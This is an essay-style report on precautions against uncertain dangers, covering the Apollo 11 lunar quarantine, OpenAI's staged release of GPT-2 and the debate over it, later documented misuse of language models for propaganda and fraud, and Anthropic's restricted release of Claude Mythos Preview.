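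The Space Science Board had warned NASA in 1960 and 1962 that protection was needed, so the council was too kind in saying that NASA accepted the need as soon as outside experts drew attention to it. Mueller himself told Congress that NASA should have recognised the need for the laboratory in 1961 instead of 1964. Three more years might have allowed NASA to design a capsule that a ship could lift unopened, or at least to finish testing the laboratory.

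### Was it mostly for show?

The New York Times ran its 2023 article under a line saying that the efforts to protect the Earth had been "mostly for show." Jordan Bimm, a historian of science at the University of Chicago, called them "planetary protection security theatre." Kraft made a similar complaint with his phrase "politically mandatory," but he thought the protection was unnecessary, whereas Bimm thought it was inadequate.

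This accusation is partly about motive, and some of the evidence supports it. NASA feared bad publicity, kept a veto over the regulators, and continued to promise full protection after it had given up on sealing the capsule. Television viewers watched men spray disinfectant on the deck of the *Hornet* after the capsule had been open to the sea.

But much of the work was sincere. Goddard, Sencer and Vishniac believed in the quarantine and fought for it, though this somewhat strained their relations with NASA. The biologists used up valuable lunar material testing dozens of species. Exposed technicians had to stay in isolation, where no television audience could see them. "Mostly for show" reasonably describes the recovery at sea and NASA's public assurances, but not the laboratory work.

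### Was it right to try?

*Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, a post by the pseudonymous writer eukaryote, is more sympathetic to the people who planned the quarantine. Nobody knew then that the Moon was sterile, eukaryote argues, and many organisms have done terrible damage in new places, such as smallpox in the Americas and rats on Pacific islands. Careful measures might therefore have been worthwhile even if the chance of harm was tiny.

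This is a good reason to try to contain lunar microbes, and it answers Kraft's claim that the whole idea was stupid. It is a weaker defense of what NASA did, because the leaky barriers would have removed only part of the risk. NASA could reasonably have spent more to close the gap at sea, or decided that the danger was too small to bother with and told the public so. Instead it paid for an elaborate laboratory and left the capsule open, which is hard to justify whether or not the danger was worth guarding against.

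Slayton's refusal to endanger the crew was nonetheless reasonable. By 1969 NASA had to choose between a real risk of drowning three men and a remote risk of releasing microbes that probably did not exist. Its mistake was ignoring the problem for so long that it faced this choice.

### A proposal to put the quarantine on the Moon

In May 2026 the microbiologist Frederick Moxley and Anthony Ricciardi, a specialist in invasive species at McGill University, proposed instead, in the journal *Ambio*, a containment laboratory on the Moon, where robots would examine samples from Mars and elsewhere before anything reached the Earth. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that they do not trust any existing or planned laboratory on Earth to contain a dangerous alien organism. They would release material only after the robots had completely sterilised it.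 They also want planners to include the laboratory in the next basic design for a lunar base, according to cislunarspace.cn's *Mars samples should be quarantined on the moon first* (2026).

The plan would avoid the worst weaknesses of the 1969 quarantine, because untested samples would not pass through the atmosphere or the sea, and robots cannot catch a disease. But it would not remove the risk from returning astronauts, whom NASA could not sterilise. Moxley and Ricciardi themselves worry that astronauts could bring home terrestrial bacteria that had become more dangerous in space. A remote laboratory would also be far more expensive and difficult to repair than the one in Houston, where engineers struggled to keep the gloves intact.

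Moxley and Ricciardi describe the probability of an extraterrestrial epidemic as "largely unknowable." Goddard said much the same about the Moon in 1965, but the case for caution is stronger with Mars, which is much more likely to have supported life. Gizmodo's writer argues that if NASA was willing to quarantine Armstrong and Aldrin for three weeks, it should at least consider the new laboratory. The Apollo quarantine is a poor precedent for that, because NASA accepted the inconvenience of isolating the astronauts but did not get most of the protection.

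## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI, a research lab in San Francisco, published only a small version of its finished language model, GPT-2, because its staff did not know how other people would use the full model. They could at least read what GPT-2 wrote, whereas the biologists of 1974 and the planners of Apollo 11 were guarding against organisms that nobody had ever seen. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released three larger versions, ending with the full model.

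### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word in a text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that determine a model's predictions. During training, a computer repeatedly compared the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, then adjusted the parameters to make that word more likely. To get an article, a user typed an opening, and the program repeatedly added a likely next word.

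OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had shared and others had upvoted. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor, GPT, but the method had changed little.

GPT-2's best-known sample began with two human-written sentences about scientists who had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued the story by inventing a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who found the unicorns' valley while exploring the mountains with companions. It also gave each unicorn four horns. OpenAI acknowledged that the model made such mistakes, sometimes describing fires that burned under water, and that a good sample usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable.

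OpenAI warned that people might use programs like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money. People already did all of these things, but OpenAI worried that a machine could do them more cheaply and on a much larger scale.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

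OpenAI did not use this phrase in its announcement. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called its decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

The stronger wording came from the press. Wired called its article "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", as the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton noted in an essay republished by Zeus News. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar headline "overwrought". According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI said it was not completely sure the model was safe, but had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous.

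But OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion. It had briefed selected journalists under embargo, so their stories all appeared at once. The Next Web complains that OpenAI's email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models in general, which made it easy to apply the general worries to GPT-2. Still, critics who ridicule OpenAI for declaring GPT-2 too dangerous to release are mostly responding to headlines, since OpenAI's position was that it was unsure and wanted to wait.

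### Why OpenAI held the model back

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reconstructs the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff and other researchers. A senior member of the lab, given the pseudonym Cameron, remembered using GPT-2 in an airport around the start of 2019 to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. He was startled by how good it had become, and colleagues grew more worried when he shared the results. Some colleagues had already told him not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018.

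The staff also wanted to set an example. AI researchers normally published their models, and Cameron thought this habit would become dangerous as models improved. Changing it would take years, so he wanted to start while the stakes were low, even if it looked like "a big joke". Then in January 2019 Google researchers mentioned in a post about a related model that it might generate realistic long articles. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to say little about the risks and wanted to raise the subject first.

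These interviews took place after the controversy, so interviewees may have remembered their motives as more far-sighted than they were. But the concern clearly predated the launch. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing, and several of its staff helped write a report that year on the malicious use of AI.

### The four releases

In February OpenAI published the smallest model, a technical paper and some code. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first described the plan as a staged release in May.

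| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Much smaller than the full model, and suitable for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the small model, but many groups could already train something similar |
| August 20 | 774 million | Several groups had rebuilt GPT-2, and monitoring had found no attempts at misuse |
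| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August model, with no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those numbers.

The lab was not well prepared to make these decisions. Cameron recalled that a colleague frightened him in April 2019 by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to judge when to release the larger models. The full model had been finished for months by then.

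### How convincing the text was

OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger models under agreements that limited how they could use them. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed the model's news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the better samples to imitate how a propagandist would work, so articles used without human selection might have seemed less credible.

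Cornell researchers also compared the models by size. On a ten-point scale of credibility, text from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model in November. By the same measure, the August release of the 774-million-parameter model was more important, accounting for more than three-quarters of the increase from the 355-million-parameter model to the full one.

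These scores suggest that from late August anyone could download a model nearly as believable as the one OpenAI was still withholding. The medium model, available from May, was clearly less convincing. The scores do not measure everything that mattered, such as how much output a spammer would have to throw away to get a million usable messages. OpenAI believed the larger models produced coherent text more easily.

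### Propaganda and detection

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. Its researchers gave models extra training on writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, and the adapted models could produce propaganda for each. The study showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group had tried it or would find it more useful than writing its own propaganda.

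Of the other two groups, the one at the University of Oregon looked for biases in the model's writing. The one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had retrained the model on a particular subject.

OpenAI built a detector that identified text from the full model about 95% of the time. Even at that accuracy, most of the text a detector flags can be human-written. Suppose a website checks a million comments, of which 10,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 9,500 machine-written comments but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment and other clues, such as information about the account.

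OpenAI published the detector even though this would help people learn to evade it. The nine months of staged release therefore produced useful research on detection, but not a defence that a website could have relied on alone.

### What the monitoring could miss

In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the lab had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases.

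In its final report on the release, OpenAI sorted possible misusers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, some of them just curious. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool. The top tier was skilled, well-funded groups, including those working for governments. OpenAI could monitor the lower tiers fairly well when they discussed their plans on public forums, but it acknowledged that state groups are hard to observe.

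OpenAI might also have missed quiet misuse by less skilled people. Machine-written comments are not labelled, and the detectors were too weak to search the whole web for them. The finding is good evidence that amateurs were not openly sharing tools or boasting of success, but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

The public could download the 774-million-parameter model for only eleven weeks before OpenAI released the full model in November. The first comparable copy of the full model had appeared just two days after the 774-million-parameter release. The monitoring therefore mostly covered models that OpenAI had considered less risky from the start.

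### Who rebuilt the model

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several others built models of similar size or larger.

| Date in 2019 | Who | Largest model | What they made public at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, similar in size to the full GPT-2 | Training code, smaller text generators and detectors |
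| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | 1.5 billion parameters | Nothing at full size |
| August | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Code, but not the trained model |
| August 22 | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, of Brown University | 1.5 billion | The full trained model |
| September | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | The full trained model |

The Grover team designed its model specifically for fake news, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team held back the largest version but gave it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked them by searching for their names online. He published the largest version in September, when similar models were already available.

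Leahy had almost no experience with the tools he used and worked on the project for about 200 hours during a university vacation. When he announced in June that he planned to release his model, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him to explain the risks in more detail. Leahy was still inclined to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm but wanted researchers to get used to being cautious before more powerful systems arrived. Leahy's model also turned out to be significantly worse than the original, as he acknowledged in *Addendum*.

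The Brown students did not withhold their model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on models like GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and they set out to show otherwise. Their model performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the version OpenAI had released two days earlier.

Leahy used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google, and the Brown students used about $500,000 worth. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show how well its chips could train large models. He also said the students had wasted most of their computing on ten versions, the first of which was the best, and that someone patient could train such a model for under $10,000.

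### The criticisms of 2019

Most of the critics spoke within days of the announcement, before anyone knew whether misuse would follow, so their judgments owe nothing to hindsight.

#### Seeking publicity

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had tried the large model but no researchers he knew of had seen it. Lipton called the announcement a PR stunt. He accepted that the lab might have been genuinely concerned, but thought it often publicised immature work by playing up safety.

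OpenAI sought attention, which it needed if it wanted to change how researchers published. Its private worries suggest that the danger was not just a pretext. But calling GPT-2 risky also made it sound like a breakthrough. Shevlane observes that a lab can hardly warn about a new ability without appearing to take credit for it, and university researchers already thought that company labs got too much credit. OpenAI could have reduced this suspicion by letting some independent researchers test the model before journalists wrote about it.

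#### Nothing special about the model

Lipton thought the work was good but ordinary, an advance that any of dozens of labs might make within a month or two. Another researcher noted on Twitter that GPT-2 had improved on the previous record for predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points, and joked, "So it's dangerous now."

How much GPT-2 improved on earlier models depends on the test. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually follow. GPT-2 lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.5 on the Wikipedia test, and from 99 to 8.6 on LAMBADA, which requires a model to use the context of a long passage. People score about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, stressed the LAMBADA result in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He also noted that nobody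 had reported a LAMBADA score for Google's strongest recent model, so GPT-2's lead may have been smaller than it looked.

A model built by familiar methods can still do something new and harmful. Lipton's point is a stronger objection as a prediction that others would soon have the same ability.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine, doubted that the ability was useful for harm at all. He pointed to the four-horned unicorns and argued that none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen examples. Cornell's results weakened his argument further, since many readers believed articles that would not have survived close inspection.

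#### Harm to open research

Zhang also argued that the field had advanced quickly because researchers shared their work, and that others might copy OpenAI's secrecy. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo-editing software. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people are harder to fool once they know that photographs can be altered. He therefore thought the best defence against machine-written text was to make everyone aware of it.

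Zelikman replied that people depend on written language far more than on photographs, so they cannot simply learn to distrust it. Zhang's argument also has a gap, because people can learn that a machine writes convincing fake news even if they can't download it. OpenAI's highly publicized announcement probably did more to spread this knowledge than a routine release would have. Zhang's argument was stronger for researchers, who did need the model itself to study it closely.

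Zellers and Vanya Cohen both believed that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from similar models, so withholding GPT-2 would slow down the defenders. Zellers told Shevlane that not releasing such models was "the biggest danger". However, his own team built a strong detector without having GPT-2, which partly counters his argument.

#### Easy replication

Anandkumar accepted that automated misinformation was a real threat, but thought that limiting access to one model would not solve it. She said in The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) that most academics could not afford to rebuild GPT-2, but governments that ran propaganda campaigns easily could. This was the best of the objections, because OpenAI had most reason to fear the people it was least able to stop.

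### The defences

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2. The day after the announcement, he estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that another group could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. But he thought this would take at least a couple of months in practice, and that people could use the time to prepare.

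Howard compared the situation to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program should help others prepare before publishing the details. Otherwise attackers can exploit it while nobody has a defence, which security researchers call a zero-day attack. But Howard also saw that withholding GPT-2 would keep it from small organisations without stopping a foreign power, and that broad access might produce better defences. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, so it is incomplete to describe him simply as a defender of the decision.

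The comparison with computer security is imperfect because a company can fix a flaw in its software but not readers' tendency to believe what they read. Shevlane and his Oxford colleague Allan Dafoe concluded in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. This weakens both the claim that defenders always gain most from publication and Howard's case for a short delay, which assumes that people can build a defence in that time.

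Other defenders argued that the staged release would set a precedent. Zelikman expected somebody to put a copy online within a few months, but thought researchers should practise on a case with limited consequences before they faced a worse one. Clark told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In the same article, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare.

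The precedent influenced other labs. The start-up Hugging Face, normally committed to open publication, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect, although it thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk. In early 2020 Google and Microsoft also kept large language models private. Shevlane attributes such decisions partly to concern about risk and partly to fear of bad publicity. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, so it is hard to tell how much of the secrecy was caution learned from GPT-2.

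The precedent might also have discouraged other labs from being open about their caution, leading them to hold back models quietly without giving a reason that others could examine. Leahy complained that the usual rule among researchers was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark himself comparing the decision to a financial trade based on a sound idea but made at the wrong time.

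### What the delay bought and what it cost

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something similar to the full GPT-2. That is longer than Lipton's month or two, largely because several groups with comparable models chose not to publish them.

This delay protected people only from those who would have downloaded the model but could not or would not rebuild it. It may have hindered some spammers and pranksters, but a government could have spent $100,000 and had its own copy by the spring. Spammers could also use the medium model from May and, from August, one almost as convincing as the full version. The delay therefore only kept a somewhat better text generator from less capable misusers for a few months.

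Withholding the model also prompted some people to copy it. Leahy said the mystique around GPT-2 made it more attractive to him, and the Brown students had wanted to study the model but could not get access. If OpenAI had let them use it, they might never have made a public copy.

The delay also did fairly little harm. Researchers without access waited up to nine months to work on the full model, though they had the 774-million-parameter version after six. Others spent time and computing power rebuilding a model that already existed. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI and supported the decision, regretted that hobbyists and start-ups could not build on the model in the meantime. The delay did not prevent anyone from training their own language model, and OpenAI's paper described how to do it.

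A short delay was reasonable at the time. OpenAI had seen a new ability whose uses it could not predict, and people were already running disinformation campaigns by hand. It could release the model later if the fears proved exaggerated, but could never take it back once published. Even Zhang accepted that a brief delay might be sensible for a risky model if OpenAI committed to a date.

OpenAI set no date, however, and it is harder to defend how little use it made of the delay. It said it wanted time to study the risks, but by August it had named only four outside partners. The Grover team say OpenAI offered them a limited demonstration of a smaller version, which was no use for their research. OpenAI could have given many more researchers supervised access to the full model without publishing it. That would have answered much of the criticism about openness, and it might have removed the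 Brown students' reason for building a copy that anyone could download.

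## What later language models show about the GPT-2 warning

By 2026 people had used stronger language models for every kind of misuse OpenAI had listed when it announced GPT-2, including fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. The best-documented cases involved ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022. The damage varied considerably by type of misuse.

### How much text machines write

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million webpages captured between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran the text through detectors, corrected for the detectors' mistakes, and estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share hardly grew before early 2023. It then rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

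Most of the growth came from obscure sites. In the tier with the fewest important links, which consists of small businesses, local groups and personal pages, 27.5% of pages contained machine text. In the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% did. In a separate audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local papers.

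These figures measure volume rather than harm, so a small business that uses a chatbot to tidy up its homepage counts the same as a propagandist with a fake newspaper.

The flat line before 2023 does not prove that GPT-2 had no effect, even though the full model had been public for three years by then. Visokay and colleagues assumed that machine text was rare before 2022 and used pages from that period to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human writing, so their low early figures partly follow from that assumption. Their sample also leaves out emails and private messages, which scammers rely on.

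### Fake news and influence operations

In October 2026 OpenAI reported a case very close to what it had feared in 2019. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters and tried to place them in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories.

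*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) describes another real campaign, whose documents still contained the prompts somebody had typed into a language model. It notes that researchers had predicted this use of language models before anyone observed it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) cites experiments in which machine-written content changed people's attitudes, and argues that AI models may have removed some of the limits that cost and slow writing once placed on propaganda.

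But propagandists also need readers, and many have struggled to find any. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts in batches. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that how popular the posting account was probably mattered more than the use of AI. The Cornell experiments of 2019 could not have shown this, because the researchers gave participants the articles to read.

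A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 had the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT to promote a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. Most of their posts drew few views, though their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI also checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. They could have generated the articles, but copying human writing was evidently easy enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a China-linked operation that did even worse, as most of its posts drew little or no visible response.

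A much larger Chinese effort came to light because one participant used ChatGPT to edit status reports. The participant described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and a set of locally run AI models, most of them Chinese. The same person had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the operators apparently went ahead without it. The work still needed hundreds of people, so it had not been automated in the way many feared, but AI may let each of them do more.

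Fooling readers is also only one of propagandists' aims. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed people who fight propaganda in Taiwan and people who make or fight it in India. They found that people used AI less to deceive than to save effort, work in several languages and evade detection. Some Indian creators made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

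Most of this evidence on reach comes from OpenAI, which can see how people use its own models but not what they do with downloaded ones. The company also has a reason to describe misuse of its product as small and under control. Its case studies show that several operations failed to find an audience, but not how many others succeeded without being noticed.

### The 2026 American midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a more public test. In mid-October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that officials feared AI-planned foreign campaigns against the vote, though it was not clear that any were under way. On October 20, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*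 links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims.

Talarico won, although he was among the most frequently deepfaked candidates of the year. The title of Javaid (2026) is reassuring: *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But Talarico could have lost votes because of the video and still won, so his victory does not show that it had no effect. His victory does count against the more dramatic prediction that convincing fakes would decide elections.

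### Fraud, impersonation and abuse

The harm is clearest in fraud. In February 2026 OpenAI described a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to young Indonesian men. A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers, helped by ChatGPT, then pressed the men to pay larger and larger sums for "missions" and deposits. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

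A second network preyed on people who had already lost money to scams. Its members invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's online crime unit, and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate, or to write replies in American English or a lawyer's style, but also to make a fake bar association membership card. The FBI issued a public warning about the scam.

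In 2019 people worried about how many messages a machine could write. The Cambodian workers also gained fluency, which let them pose as lawyers in a language they may not have written well. They still needed advertisements, payment channels and staff. Romance scams are much older than AI, and swindlers once ran other frauds by letter and telegraph. OpenAI's cases therefore show that criminals find language models useful, but not how much more money victims lost because of them. Estimating that would require national fraud figures that separate out AI's contribution.

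Abuse is even harder to measure. The Chinese operators falsely reported dissidents' accounts to social media companies, posted in bulk, forged documents and impersonated American officials to frighten critics. View counts are the wrong measure here because a threat or a phishing email, unlike propaganda, can do its damage with one reader.

### A warning about GPT-2 and a warning about its successors

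In 2019 OpenAI warned that people might misuse GPT-2 and that technologies of this kind were "reducing the cost of generating fake content". One can accept the second warning while doubting the first. The Next Web insisted at the time that there was "nothing definitively dangerous about this particular text generator", and what people later did with ChatGPT does not refute that claim.

The warning has held up well as a forecast about later models. Fake content became much cheaper to produce, and governments and scammers adopted the tools for roughly the purposes OpenAI had listed. The forecast was weaker on reach, since cheaper text did not make it cheap to reach an audience. The warning remains unconfirmed for GPT-2 itself, because the well-documented cases of recent years involve far more capable models.

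A Cambodian scam centre's use of a language model in 2026 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was right to hold GPT-2 back, because withholding one model for nine months in 2019 could not stop anybody from using a different one later. Critics who took the quiet of late 2019 as proof that the delay was foolish were also mistaken, since some misuse could easily have escaped OpenAI's monitoring. Outcome bias can distort the judgment in either direction. Judging the delay requires asking what people could have done with GPT-2 in those nine months and what OpenAI knew about that.

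Later misuse could support the delay only if the delay taught companies a habit that reduced harm. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that staged release never caught on. Companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, often through services they controlled. OpenAI could ban the Cambodian accounts because the scammers were using its servers. It could not have banned people who had downloaded GPT-2, and it has no control over the models that the Chinese operators ran themselves. Controlling access did more than a delay would have, but only against users who depended on the company.

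### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first. It offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

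Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos immediately reminded journalists of GPT-2. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* called GPT-2 the last time a major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public. Jack Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 decision for OpenAI, had since co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this history to dismiss the warning. He wrote in June that these people had been "running literally the same play for seven years" and summed it up as "Scare, hype, release." He also called the 2019 announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", although OpenAI had not used the phrase "too dangerous to release" in the post.

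A commenter called minimaxir went further in *GPT-2* (2026), a thread started by AbuAssar on the forum Hacker News. Minimaxir thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when "robust text generation (by 2019 standards) was a complete unknown". The commenter believed that people understood the social effects of better language models by 2026, so declaring Mythos dangerous looked more like a marketing gimmick. This argument defends OpenAI well but is a weak objection to Anthropic, because people may understand machine-written text much better than in 2019 and still not know how they would cope with cheap, expert hacking by AI.

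Others thought Claude Mythos was a different case from GPT-2. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that calling a model too dangerous is "a great way to build buzz", but wrote that "in this case I expect their caution is warranted". Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called the fear about GPT-2 overblown and Anthropic's case credible. The Decoder also contrasted the two models, writing that GPT-2 "produced passable text at best".

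Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was roughly what one should expect given its size and the time that had passed, but that it had crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became "quite scary". A steady trend can justify a sudden precaution if it passes a dangerous point, so critics who showed that Mythos was an incremental advance had not shown that the restriction was unnecessary.

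### The evidence in 2019 and in 2026

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Fake or abusive text and scams | Break-ins to computer systems |
| Company's main evidence | Samples of text and its own staff's trials | Thousands of serious software flaws, few of them made public |
| Early outside evidence | Four research partners, with results six months later | A British government test and some repaired flaws, within weeks |
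| Known misuse of similar tools | OpenAI had found no actual case by November 2019 | Criminals had already used AI in break-ins |
| Access during the restriction | Smaller versions for everyone | About 50 organisations |

Understanding AI gives two examples of earlier break-ins. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude, Anthropic's existing model, to help steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from Mexico's government. The same month, Amazon announced that AI tools had helped Russian hackers get through more than 600 firewalls. Anthropic was therefore warning that a known kind of crime would get worse, whereas OpenAI had warned of a kind that nobody had yet seen committed with a language model.

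Outsiders could also check a little of Anthropic's evidence. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found both the old lines and the recent fix in OpenBSD's public code history. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had separately noticed that AI-written reports of flaws, once mostly worthless, had suddenly become good. His remark supports the claim that AI had become dangerous in this field, but not the claim that Mythos was much better than its rivals.

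Anthropic kept most of the evidence private. It said that about 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so it could not safely describe them. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it meant the public had to take the company's word.

Some of the published results were less alarming than they sounded. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview successfully exploited known flaws 72% of the time, while Anthropic's previous best model did so less than 1% of the time. But the test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, and most of the successes depended on two flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since fixed.

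The British government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Mythos completed 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. However, the simulated networks it was tested on had hardly any defences, and Quinn, a journalist at Digit, reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could seriously threaten a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, but still considered Mythos "a big deal".

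In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest sceptical case. He pointed out that earlier models could already find serious flaws. Mythos had scored 83.1% on a well-known test against 66.6% for its predecessor, which looked to him like solid, ordinary progress. He also cited an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all found a flaw that Anthropic had advertised.

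A reader replied in the comments that this experiment was much easier than what Mythos had done. The researchers had shown the small models the faulty code, often with a hint, while Mythos had to find it in a whole program. The researchers admitted this in their report. The reader was right, and the difference is large, because finding the faulty code is much of the work. Newport's broader advice, to discount companies' claims until outsiders have tested them, is still sound.

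### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. The April debate often treated these two skills as one.

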